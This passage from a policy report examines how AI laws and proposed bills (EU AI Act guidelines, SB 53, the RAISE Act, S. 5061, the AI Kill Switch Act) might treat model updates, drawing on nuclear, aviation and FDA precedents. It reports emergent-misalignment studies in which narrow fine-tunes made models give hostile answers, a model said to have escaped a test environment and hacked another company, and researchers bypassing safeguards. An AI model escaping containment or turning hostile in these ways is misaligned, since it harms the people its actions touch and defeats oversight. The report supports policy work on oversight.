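The last column applies if the modifier neither knows nor can estimate how much computing power the original took. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is then a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. In this example, that is thirty times lower than the threshold that applies when the original figure is known. A company that used 5 × 10²⁴ operations might therefore acquire duties that it would have avoided if the developer had published its training figure.

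When the modifier does know the figure, the threshold is very high. In the example, it equals the amount of compute at which S. 2938 starts to treat a model as advanced. The European Commission accepts that few modifications may reach the threshold at present and describes it as forward-looking. In its *General FAQ*, it expects modifiers to become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". But the guidelines are not binding, and the compute figure is only an indication. The Commission could still argue that a small fine-tune that removed a model's refusals had significantly changed its systemic risk, even though a start-up relying on the one-third figure would have had little warning.

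The threshold does not apply to the original developer. Under the guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, which builds its general abilities. Anything the developer does to it afterwards, before or after release, is part of the same model's life. The law firm Orrick's summary, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), confirms that the developer's own fine-tuning never creates a new model. The developer in the example could add another 2 × 10²⁶ operations, two thirds of the original amount, and still have the same model.

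Who counts as the modifier can be unclear when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. If the weights never leave the developer's servers, the change might count as the developer's own, and the threshold would then be irrelevant.

This generous treatment works in the AI Act because a provider's duties continue for as long as the model is in use. The provider must keep its documentation up to date and, for a model with systemic risk, assess the risks continuously, with more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions. The distinction between old and new models therefore matters little under the Act, as long as the same company is responsible. But if an approval law copied the definition, one approval would cover every version the developer built on the same pre-training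 run, much as under the narrow reading of S. 5616.

### Small fine-tunes with wide effects

A compute test is based on the assumption that the effect of a change grows with the computing power used, which is fair for general ability but poor for behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with code that contained security flaws, without mentioning the flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the model gave answers hostile to human interests about 20% of the time, including some that recommended that AI enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no hostile answers to those questions.

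Betley and colleagues also trained one comparison model on secure code and another on insecure code that users had requested for a security class, and neither changed in this way. All the fine-tunes were of similar size, so a compute test would treat them alike, even though only one changed the model's behaviour far outside programming.

OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, but a rough calculation shows how far such a fine-tune falls below the European threshold. If each of the 6,000 examples has 500 tokens, or word fragments, they contain three million tokens in total. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter (the individual numbers that make up a model's weights). If the model has a trillion parameters, the fine-tune therefore takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. A threshold of 10²⁶ is more than five million times higher.

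*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports similar effects from fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, reckless financial advice and dangerous tips on extreme sports. The fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared in models with only half a billion parameters.

In both experiments, the researchers deliberately chose harmful training data and looked for questions that would reveal its effect, so the percentages don't measure how often a developer's ordinary updates go wrong. The experiments do show that using little compute isn't evidence that an update is safe. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the bill's fine-tuning threshold starting in 2027, but a threshold low enough to cover these experiments would also cover most ordinary fine-tuning.

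### Measured capability

A capability test compares what a model can do before and after a change. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* contains a simple version. A developer would publish a system card, a document summarising a model's tests and safeguards, when it released a new model or added "a substantial and new capability to an existing model".

This wording fits Update C well, because operating a browser is a new capability. It fits Update B less well, because the model could probably find some software flaws before the developer retrained it. Its higher hacking scores might therefore be a substantial improvement but not a new capability. Replacing "and" with "or" would solve that problem, but it would also cover many features that are new but not substantial.

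A regulator could be more precise and set a numerical margin. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* suggests that specific capability criteria may belong in regulations rather than statutes, particularly if they need frequent revision. But a precise margin triggers needless reviews unless the tests are large. Suppose a hacking test has 200 tasks, the model solves 40% of them, and a rise of more than five percentage points triggers a review. The regulator draws fresh tasks each time so that developers cannot train on them. A model whose ability had not changed would still exceed the margin about 15% of the time by chance. A developer that tested thirty such versions a year could expect four or five needless reviews. With 2,000 tasks, the chance falls below one in a thousand, but a test that large would be expensive if it used long tasks that need human graders.

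Missed changes are harder to prevent. A capability test can miss abilities that nobody thought to test, as well as changes in which requests a model refuses. Evaluators often try to get round refusals to measure a model's full ability. A model that refuses every request to write malicious code then gets the same score as one that always complies, if both could write the code equally well. To detect changes in safeguards, a regulator also has to test the model with them switched on.

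### "Substantially modified" in California and New York

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Every report must cover basic facts such as intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

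The Act does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a report. OpenAI could set a minimum gain in capability, Anthropic could use a list of features, and Google could leave the decision to a committee, and all three could comply. Smaller frontier developers must also produce the basic report, but they don't have to explain how they apply the phrase.

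A large developer must follow its own framework, so a clear definition of "substantially modified" there would bind it, but the developer can rewrite that definition. If the rewrite is a material change, the developer has 30 days to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change. It could therefore loosen its test, release an update without a report, and publish its reasons a few weeks later. California's Department of Technology must review several of the Act's definitions every year, including "frontier model" but not "substantially modified".

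The newsletter post *More on SB 53* objected that the bill did not make clear whose modifications count. The reporting duty falls on a frontier developer that deploys the modified version, and the bill defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to train a frontier model. A start-up that used 10²⁰ operations to remove a downloaded model's refusals would probably not qualify. The original developer would not be deploying the altered copy, so most likely nobody would have to report on it. S. 2938 covers anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system, but it leaves that phrase just as vague.

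New York's RAISE Act uses the same words. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they decide that a model has changed substantially. It also lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services make rules, which could include a single definition for all developers, whereas SB 53 leaves the definition to each company. A large developer that breaks its own framework or fails to publish a required report faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

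The RAISE Act bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless they file a current disclosure statement and pay their share of the office's costs. This resembles a licence, but the office has no express power to refuse a statement because a model is dangerous. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information in it changes materially. A new version of a model would not normally require an early renewal, because the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts.

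How strict the phrase is will depend on how state officials read the companies' frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes SB 53 as leaving companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the means to check their claims. The report treats the level of detail in the frameworks as one of the main choices California still has to make. A framework that promised a report after "material" changes without defining the word would not settle which changes count.

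### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the EU's AI Office a model report explaining why they consider the model's systemic risks acceptable. They must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to think something has materially undermined this explanation. The code's examples of what could do this include further training, access to new tools and more computing power at run time.

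If the developer made the change itself, it must finish the new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the changed version. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as models that have not changed. The AI Office does not have to approve the update first, so this is not a licence either.

The code gives developers more guidance than either state law because it ties the word "materially" to a particular document, the developer's last report. A developer can check whether each reason in that report still holds. If the report relied on the model being unable to browse the web, adding a browser clearly undermines it, even if the change took little computing power.

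The Commission's guidelines use similar reasoning in a narrower case. A provider can try to persuade the Commission that a model above 10²⁵ operations does not present systemic risks. If the Commission agrees, the provider must notify it again when any of the facts behind that decision change substantially.

### Effect on the safety argument

Nuclear regulators have the most developed test of this kind. Every US reactor has a safety analysis report, in which the operator describes the plant, the accidents that could happen and the calculations showing that the plant would cope. Under section 50.59 of the nuclear regulations, which eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* sets out in full, an operator may change the plant or its procedures without approval if the change leaves this analysis broadly intact. The change must not require new technical specifications, the operating limits written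 into the licence. It must also meet none of eight criteria. The operator needs a licence amendment before making a change that would:

1. make an accident covered by the report more than minimally more frequent;
2. make important safety equipment more than minimally more likely to malfunction;
3. make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse;
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse;
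5. create the possibility of a new type of accident;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a new kind of result;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that contain radioactive material;
8. depart from the methods of evaluation used in the report.

The operator writes down its reasons for concluding that a change needs no amendment. It keeps records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and sends the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) brief descriptions at least every 24 months.

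Several of the criteria would work well for AI. A regulator could require a safety report for each approved model, listing the ways the model might cause serious harm, the safeguards against each and the tests that support the conclusions. Update B would need approval because it makes a listed harm, a successful cyberattack, more likely. Update C would need approval because a model that can act through a browser could cause a new type of accident. A compute test would not flag Update C, and would flag Update B only if the retraining used an enormous amount of compute.

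The eighth criterion would stop a developer from hiding a problem by changing its tests. Without a new review, a nuclear operator can alter part of an evaluation method if the results are conservative or essentially the same, or switch to a method that the NRC has approved for the purpose. A developer could likewise replace an outdated hacking test with a harder one, but would need permission to substitute an easier one.

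The criteria on new accidents and new malfunctions would cause the most false alarms, because they make no allowance for minimal changes. Engineers can list the main ways a reactor might fail, but a general-purpose model has so many uses that a developer could imagine a new type of accident for almost any tool, even a calendar. An AI version would need to limit these criteria to accidents above a certain severity.

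The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has already loosened a test that was too sensitive. Until a 1999 revision, its rule required approval for any change that involved an "unreviewed safety question", which, read literally, included even a tiny increase in the probability of an accident (Federal Register, 1999). The revision introduced the allowance for minimal increases. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule that follows a May 2025 executive order, would loosen section 50.59 further. Operators could use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase in accidents or malfunctions was minimal. They could also change some methods without review if they had an acceptable programme for checking their models and simulations.

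AI developers could not easily do the same, because they lack the decades of failure data that reactor operators have for pumps and valves. For them, "more than minimal" would depend on test scores and judgement.

### How thirty small changes pass every test

Update D, the series of thirty small fine-tunes, can get through all four tests without triggering a new review. Suppose the model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations complies with 2% of dangerous requests when the regulator first reviews it. Each fine-tune again uses 10²⁴ operations and raises that share by half a percentage point, so by the end of the year the model complies with 17% of dangerous requests.

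- **Computing power.** Each fine-tune uses about 0.3% of the original training compute. All thirty together use 10%, still far below one third. Under the European guidelines, the threshold would not apply to the original developer in any case.
- **Measured capability.** The model has become more willing to help with dangerous tasks, but no better at them. If evaluators get round the refusals to measure its full ability, the scores stay the same all year.
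- **Safety argument.** A rise of half a point looks minimal. Section 50.59 treats the changes that an operator has already evaluated as part of the safety report when it evaluates the next one. If an AI rule did the same, the developer would compare the fourth fine-tune with a model that complied with 3.5% of dangerous requests instead of 2%.
- **Legal wording.** SB 53 and the RAISE Act refer to a modified version of an "existing" model. The developer can take that to mean the version already in use, and no fine-tune substantially modifies the one before it.

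A fixed baseline would close most of these gaps. The developer would keep a copy of the version the regulator last fully reviewed and compare every later version with it, with the safeguards switched on. Under the five-point limit from the aviation example, the tenth fine-tune would bring the share to 7% and trigger a new review. The method works with the safety argument, legal wording and any test that measures what the model does for users. It would not fix the compute test, because the total compute would still be too small.

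Comparing versions directly is also more reliable than adding up the measured effect of each change, the method aviation regulators use for an aircraft's weight. Suppose a developer tests each version on 1,000 dangerous requests. The original complies with about 20, and each fine-tune adds about five. A difference of five could easily be chance, so the developer might honestly record "no measurable change" thirty times, and the running total would stay at zero. But comparing the original with even the tenth fine-tune would show an increase from about 20 to about 70, which is very unlikely to be chance.

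Keeping the old version also lets the developer compare it with the current one after the test changes. If the regulator adopts a better test in June, the developer can run it on both the January model and the current one. Storing a set of weights costs little compared with training them, but the developer also has to preserve the system prompt, classifiers and tools used with them.

The baseline still has to move at some point, and each move allows more drift. If the regulator reviewed and accepted the tenth fine-tune, that version would become the new baseline, and the share of dangerous requests the model goes along with could climb from 7% to 12% before the next review. The seventh criterion in Section 50.59 partly addresses this, because the limit on a radiation barrier does not move just because earlier changes used up some of the margin. An AI licence could similarly cap the share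 of dangerous requests at, say, 8%. The thirteenth fine-tune would exceed that cap even if the regulator had approved the tenth.

### Who applies the test

The table shows how each test would probably treat the four updates if the developer compared each version only with the one before it.

| Test | A: safety repair | B: better at hacking | C: browser and tools | D: thirty fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
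| One third of original compute | No review | No review, unless the retraining is huge | No review | No review |
| Measured capability | No review | Review, if someone tests hacking | Review, if someone tests with the tools | No review |
| Effect on safety argument | No review, if other risks stay the same | Review, if someone tests hacking | Review | No review |
| "Substantially modified" | Probably no review | Probably review | Unclear | Probably no review |

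The compute test causes few false alarms but misses nearly everything that matters in these examples. Its main strength is that an outsider can check it, because training leaves records of the chips used and the hours they ran. The safety-argument test comes closest to the right answers for A, B and C, but it requires the most judgement, which an outsider can check only by reading the safety report and perhaps repeating the tests.

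The company that wants to release a change is the first to apply each of the four tests. Companies that modify models in Europe count their own computing operations, California's large developers write their own definitions, and nuclear operators do their own evaluations. Companies also set the capability thresholds in their voluntary safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve such policies. In practice, the tests differ in who can overrule the company and how soon. The NRC may not see a summary of a change for up to 24 months. At Anthropic's 2026 pace, a report covering 24 months would include about 32 launches.

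The consequences of finding a change substantial also affect how honestly companies decide. SB 53 requires a developer that finds a change substantial to publish a document, which most frontier developers do for major releases anyway. Under an approval law, the same finding could delay a release by months, which would give a company a strong reason to split one large update into several small ones, or to choose the comparison that made the change look smallest. An approval law that borrowed the words "substantially modified" from California would therefore need to prevent the developer from choosing the definition, the baseline or the required tests, even if the developer still ran the tests.

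## Notice to the regulator and powers to stop a release

Under a notification duty, a developer tells the regulator about an update and may release it unless the regulator acts, whereas under an approval rule the developer would have to wait for permission. If a regulator received 30 filings and had time to read only five, the other 25 updates would go out under a notification duty but be held up under an approval rule.

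A notification duty can come with a waiting period, a power to stop the change, both or neither. The FDA's 30-day supplements have both. S. 5616 had a power to prohibit but no fixed waiting period. California's SB 53 has neither. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as states whose frontier AI laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A federal bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 has a waiting period but no power to stop a release.

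### When the regulator hears about a change

Notice before release gives officials time to test a model before anyone outside the company depends on it. But developers usually keep working on a model until launch. OpenAI would have had to hand over GPT-6 Sol by 8 August to give a regulator 45 days with it before its release on 22 September 2026. If every later correction restarted the 45 days, OpenAI would have had to stop improving the model on 8 August. Otherwise, officials might have spent six weeks testing a version that customers never received. A workable rule would let the developer make corrections during the wait if it sent each new version to the regulator and repeated the main safety tests.

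Notifying the regulator at release causes no delay, and the regulator begins testing when users get the change. This suits changes that a developer can reverse in minutes, such as a new system prompt on its own servers. It is poorly suited to published weights, which the developer cannot take back.

Periodic reports arrive too late to prevent a bad release, but they show trends that can be hard to see in single notices. They could also cover small changes that would overwhelm a regulator if each were reported separately. The twice-yearly audits in the Great American AI Act, which Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* describes as a discussion draft, would also give the government information after a delay.

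All three depend on the developer knowing that it has made a change worth reporting, so they miss mistakes such as OpenAI's accidental cut to GPT-5.2's thinking time. Incident reporting covers some of these cases because harm or a near miss triggers the duty to report.

### What a regulator needs to judge a change

To find out how an update had changed a model's behaviour, officials would need to run the old and new versions side by side, each with the classifiers, system prompt and tools that users would get. Access to the new weights is not enough, because officials would learn almost nothing about the change in behaviour by comparing them with the old ones.

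The regulator would also need a short account of what the developer changed and why, with test results for both versions. The developer should include tests on which the new version did worse and list the risks it didn't test. For Update B, the regulator would learn nothing about hacking from a filing that contained only coding scores, but if the developer admitted in the filing that nobody had run the hacking tests, the regulator would know where to start.

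The filing should also explain how the developer could undo the change and how long that would take. A regulator can reasonably allow a reversible update to be released quickly, as long as the developer keeps the old version ready to run.

Some information in these notices must stay secret. A notice about Update A, the safety repair, would describe the phrasing that defeats the safeguards, so publishing it before the repair was released would let anyone use that phrasing.

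### Warner's July bill: 21 days for the National Security Agency

The US Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061) would require a provider to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model at least 21 days before introducing it into commerce. Access would include the model's weights, along with the configuration files and software needed to run it. The provider would also have to enter the model in a public registry run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

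The pre-release testing section of S. 5061 has no clause on updates. Like S. 5616, it doesn't specify whether the duty applies to every retrained version or only to the first release. The registry provisions don't clarify this either, since they call for rules on adding, contesting and removing entries but don't mention amending them.

The bill's definition of a frontier model could support either side of an argument over whether a modified model requires new NSA access. It covers a model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk, so a provider could argue that the NSA already considers possible modifications when it first tests the model and doesn't need to see them again. But the definition also includes a "system combining multiple artificial intelligence models". A chatbot with a separate AI classifier is arguably such a system,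 so removing the classifier might create a different system and require new access. S. 5616 had no comparable wording for changes to safeguards.

A provider that failed to give access would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. Before suing, however, the Attorney General would have to give the provider seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over. A developer unsure whether an update needed 21 days' notice could therefore release it, wait for a complaint and return to the old version if one came. This protects developers who make an honest mistake, but it also lets them skip notice in every doubtful case with little risk of a fine.

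The NSA could not stop a release under these provisions. It would share "voluntary" security guidance, and the provider could launch on schedule whatever the guidance contained. The notice would still be of some use, because S. 5061 would create a secure test-bed where operators of critical infrastructure could try a model against their own systems before its public release. A power company might use the three weeks to find and repair flaws that the model could exploit.

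### The 45-day bill and Cruz's objection

Warner's second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, goes further. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), it would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and require frontier developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. The board would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would also need safety plans and would have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

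Roll Call describes a duty for "new AI models" and mentions no separate rule for modified ones. If every retrained version counted as new, Anthropic's 2026 release pace would usually have left it with two models waiting. Because the waits can overlap, it could still have launched just as often, but each model would have reached customers six weeks later. If only a newly trained base model counted, the developer would wait once for that model and could then release retrained versions of it without waiting again. A statute would need to choose one of these meanings or apply the duty to only some retrained versions.

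On 29 September 2026, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. He argued that the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state AI laws. He warned against legislating hastily or in a closed manner, and described AI as a race with China.

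Cruz's complaint about authority is more about the board's power to set and enforce standards than about the notice. A bill could keep the 45 days' access and send disputes about releases to a judge. That would address one of his objections, but not his demand to deal with state laws, on which the parties are further apart. Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor, argued that rules should be mandatory because companies nearing huge stock market listings would put shareholders first. Andy Kim also spoke in favour, and in a newspaper article the same day, the Republican Josh Hawley called for mandatory testing before deployment.

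Warner promised on 1 October to keep pushing the bill (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

### Why notice needs a power to act

Suppose a regulator receives Update B 45 days before release, runs its own tests and finds that the model can break into hospital networks. Without the power to block the release, it can only warn the developer and brief the hospitals. Many developers would listen, partly because ignoring such a warning would look very bad in court later. But a company close behind a rival has a reason to dispute the tests, and the regulator could not stop it from releasing the update anyway.

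A regulator that has the power to stop a release but gets no notice of it can intervene only after learning of a problem from an incident report, a journalist or a victim. It may also choose the wrong remedy if it has never seen the previous version and doesn't know whether going back to that version would help.

The government had no power designed for stopping a release in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models after a report that researchers had bypassed one model's safeguards. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended everyone's access because it could not check nationality in real time. A narrower power might have let the department order Anthropic to fix the safeguards while the rest of the service kept running.

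### Blocking a release

In the late summer of 2026, Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a draft Senate bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on the talks, based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with them. A company could challenge the government's decision in federal court. Developers would also owe a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators had published no text and had not settled how strong the blocking power should be.

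The duty of care and the blocking power would treat updates differently. A duty to design products safely continues as long as the developer keeps changing them, so it covers a fine-tune or a new tool whether or not the result counts as a new model. A power to block "releases" covers an update only if the update counts as a release. For that power to work on updates, the draft would also need to require developers to notify the government before they ship one.

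A right to go to court protects developers less than it appears to, because models go out of date quickly. If a judge took three months to overturn a wrongful block, OpenAI would probably have replaced the blocked version two or three times by then, at its 2026 pace. But suspending the block during the case would let the public use the disputed model throughout. A deadline of a week or two for a first court decision would be fairer to both sides.

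### Shutting down a model already in use

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), a US House bill, deals with models after release. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company. Covered developers would have to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their models. The Secretary of Homeland Security, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, could order them to use it (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

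An order would have to follow a covered incident. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* gives the examples of a loss of control and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Companies that defied an order could owe up to $20 million a day, and those without a working kill switch up to $2 million a day. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reported that the bill also calls for graduated responses, incident reports and the preservation of forensic records. If those records identified the version running at the time, they would help investigators work out which update caused an incident.

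An incident triggers the power, so nobody has to decide whether the model is new. A shutdown order could apply equally to an original release, a fine-tune or an old model with a new tool. The bill's coverage rules may still handle new versions badly. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, they cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training compute cost more than $100 million. A newly launched version has earned almost nothing, so unless the rules count revenue across versions, the newest model would be the least likely to have a kill switch. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which would write the detailed rules, could probably fix this.

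The outline of the SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released on 19 November, would allow earlier intervention. It combines safety frameworks and incident reporting with civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Serious and immediate danger is a lower threshold than ten deaths, so officials could act on a bad test result, but it is also vaguer, so developers would have more room to contest it. Maloy wants developers to show that they have "done their homework" before a system goes into wide use, and wants outsiders to check the work. Whether developers would have to repeat that work for an update depends on the bill's text, on which the sponsors are still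 seeking advice.

### Ordering a repair

Stopping a model is a blunt remedy when the regulator mainly wants the developer to fix it. Aviation regulators have a more precise remedy, the airworthiness directive. The FAA issues one when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. The directive can require inspections, restrict how operators fly the aircraft, or specify a repair and a deadline. Operators can propose another way to reach the same level of safety.

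A regulator can combine a suspension with an ordered change, as the FAA did with the Boeing 737 MAX. It grounded the aircraft in March 2019 after two crashes. In November 2020 it ordered operators to install new flight control software, among other changes, before flying the aircraft again.

An AI regulator could use a similar order to require Update A, instead of letting the developer keep offering the faulty version. The order could set a deadline for the repair and require a temporary classifier until then. It would have to describe the result, such as the model refusing a set of test requests, because officials can't specify which weights to alter the way the FAA can specify a part. An AI law would also have to exempt ordered repairs from any waiting period. Otherwise the regulator could order a fix that the developer could not lawfully release for 45 days.

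None of these powers can recall published weights. S. 5061 lets a provider escape a lawsuit by withdrawing its model from commerce, but a company that had published the weights might not be able to do that. In August, Lieu urged Congress to pass his bill this year and spoke of hacks by "advanced closed-weight models", which a developer can switch off (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

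Airworthiness directives cover aircraft that the manufacturer no longer controls because they bind the operators, and aircraft are registered. An AI law could similarly order cloud companies to stop hosting a dangerous model. That would cut off many ordinary users, but not people running copies on private hardware or abroad. Regulators can reliably intervene on published weights only before release, which is a good reason to require a longer wait before publishing a model than before changing one available only through an API.

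### Where the bills stand

Congress has passed none of these proposals. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

| Proposal | Notice before release | Power to stop a model | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5061 (Warner, July) | 21 days' access for the NSA | None in its testing provisions | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act (Warner, September) | 45 days' access for a new board | Enforceable standards | Cruz blocked passage on 29 September |
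| Senate duty-of-care draft | Undecided | Block on release, with a challenge in court | Talks stalled in September, no text published |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No general duty reported | Slowdown or shutdown after an incident | Introduced in the House on 23 July |
| SAFE AI Act | Details to come in the bill | Emergency authority | Outline released on 19 November |

PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th) Congressional Activities* lists no hearings or other committee work on Warner's July bill, which went to the committee Cruz chairs. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether the senators in the negotiations could even introduce a bill before the election. Representative Jay Obernolte also introduced a bill in the House in July, the FRONTIER Act.

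### A 45-day wait applied to the test updates

Suppose users report the flaw behind Update A on 1 March, and the developer has trained and tested a repair by 3 March. If the 45-day wait applies to every new set of weights and has no exceptions, the developer can't release the repair until 17 April. Anyone who knows the phrasing can use it for 47 days after the report. In the meantime, the developer could take the model offline or rely on a classifier, if the rule allowed that without notice. If the repair had its own fault, releasing a correction would require another 45-day wait.

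With an emergency exception, the developer releases the repair on 3 March and sends the board its test results the same day. The flaw stays open for two days instead of 47, and the board can use the next 45 days to check whether the repair made anything else worse. The developer would have to decide what counts as an emergency, since waiting for officials to agree would delay the repair. To discourage abuse, the exception could cover only changes that fix a known flaw, and the board could withdraw it from a developer that repeatedly used it for other changes.

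For Update B, the point release that is better at hacking, 45 days should be long enough to run serious hacking tests and warn the companies most at risk. To stop the release, the board would then need either a standard that the model had breached or a power to block it. The AI Kill Switch Act would not help until the model had caused an incident. The emergency exception should not cover the release, even if it includes a safety repair.

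Update C, which adds a browser and other tools, could avoid the wait because the developer is not releasing a new model. To cover it, a notification duty would have to mention new tools expressly. Powers to intervene later deal with this update better, since a shutdown order covers the model and any tools connected to it. An order to disconnect the browser would be better still, because it would remove the new risk and leave customers with the text service they had before.

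The thirty fine-tunes in Update D would come about twelve days apart, so three or four would be waiting at any time. The developer would be training each version on top of others that no user had yet tried. Each filing would describe a trivial change. A quarterly report would show seven or eight of these changes together, with test results for the first and latest versions, giving officials a much better chance of noticing that the refusals had weakened. If officials then ordered the developer to return to the last fully tested version, the order would undo that weakening but also every safety repair made since.

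## Classes of change approved in advance

Under a pre-agreed change class, the regulator approves a kind of change before the developer makes any. The developer describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each must pass and the risks involved. The regulator reviews this plan once, often together with the original product. The developer can then make any change that fits the plan and passes the tests. Any other change goes through the ordinary procedure. If the regulator handled updates one at a time, the developer would have to write thirty filings for the small fine-tunes in Update D, and officials would have to read them.

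The FDA already approves plans for future changes to medical devices that use AI, and drug regulators approve similar plans for changes in how companies make medicines.

### The FDA's change plans for medical AI

A company that changes its diagnostic software in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new FDA submission. In December 2022 Congress created an exception for changes consistent with a "predetermined change control plan" that the agency has authorised. The current guidance on these plans is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It recommends the same three parts as the FDA's December 2024 edition, which sets them out as follows:

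- The description of modifications lists each planned change and how the device should perform afterwards.
- The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update, with pass marks fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect.

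The FDA wants a short list of specific, testable changes. A company might retrain its model on more data from the same kinds of patients, or make it accept images from another manufacturer's scanner. By law, the changed device must keep its original intended use.

The company tests each new version against both the original device and the latest version. If a change fails and the company cannot resolve the failure, it records the result and does not make the change. If the change passes, the company documents it in its own files and releases it. A company that departs from its plan generally breaks the law, and the FDA can seize the device or seek an injunction. Changing the plan usually requires a new submission.

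The rules also limit the gradual drift that reviewers have found when the FDA clears each device based on its similarity to an earlier one. If a company seeks clearance by comparing its product with a device that has a change plan, it must use the version the FDA authorised, before any changes under the plan. Once the FDA has cleared a changed version in a later submission, companies can use that version for comparison.

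*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes a plan in use for Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The retrained version had to meet the original's targets for both detecting the disease and ruling it out. The developers tested it on patients whose data they had not used in training, and checked that it was no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

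### How often companies update and use plans

*Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied how companies updated medical AI before change plans were available. It traced 416 devices through 567 FDA authorisations up to July 2023. Companies had updated 101 of the devices at least once. The most common update, in 55 devices, added a new task, such as finding fractures in ankles as well as wrists. Companies reported retraining only six devices on new data, but this may be an undercount because they described the changes to another 22 only vaguely. The study also missed any change too small to need a new authorisation.

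The same researchers then tested how retraining a model for a new hospital affects its accuracy. They trained models to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays from one of three US hospitals and tested them on X-rays from the other two. They measured accuracy on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A model trained at the National Institutes of Health scored 0.645 on patients from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. After fine-tuning on 5,000 Boston X-rays, it scored 0.883 there, but its score at its original hospital fell from 0.835 to 0.691. Fine-tuning had the same effect in all six pairings of original and new hospital, with an average gain of 0.075 at the new hospital and an average loss of 0.176 at the original one.

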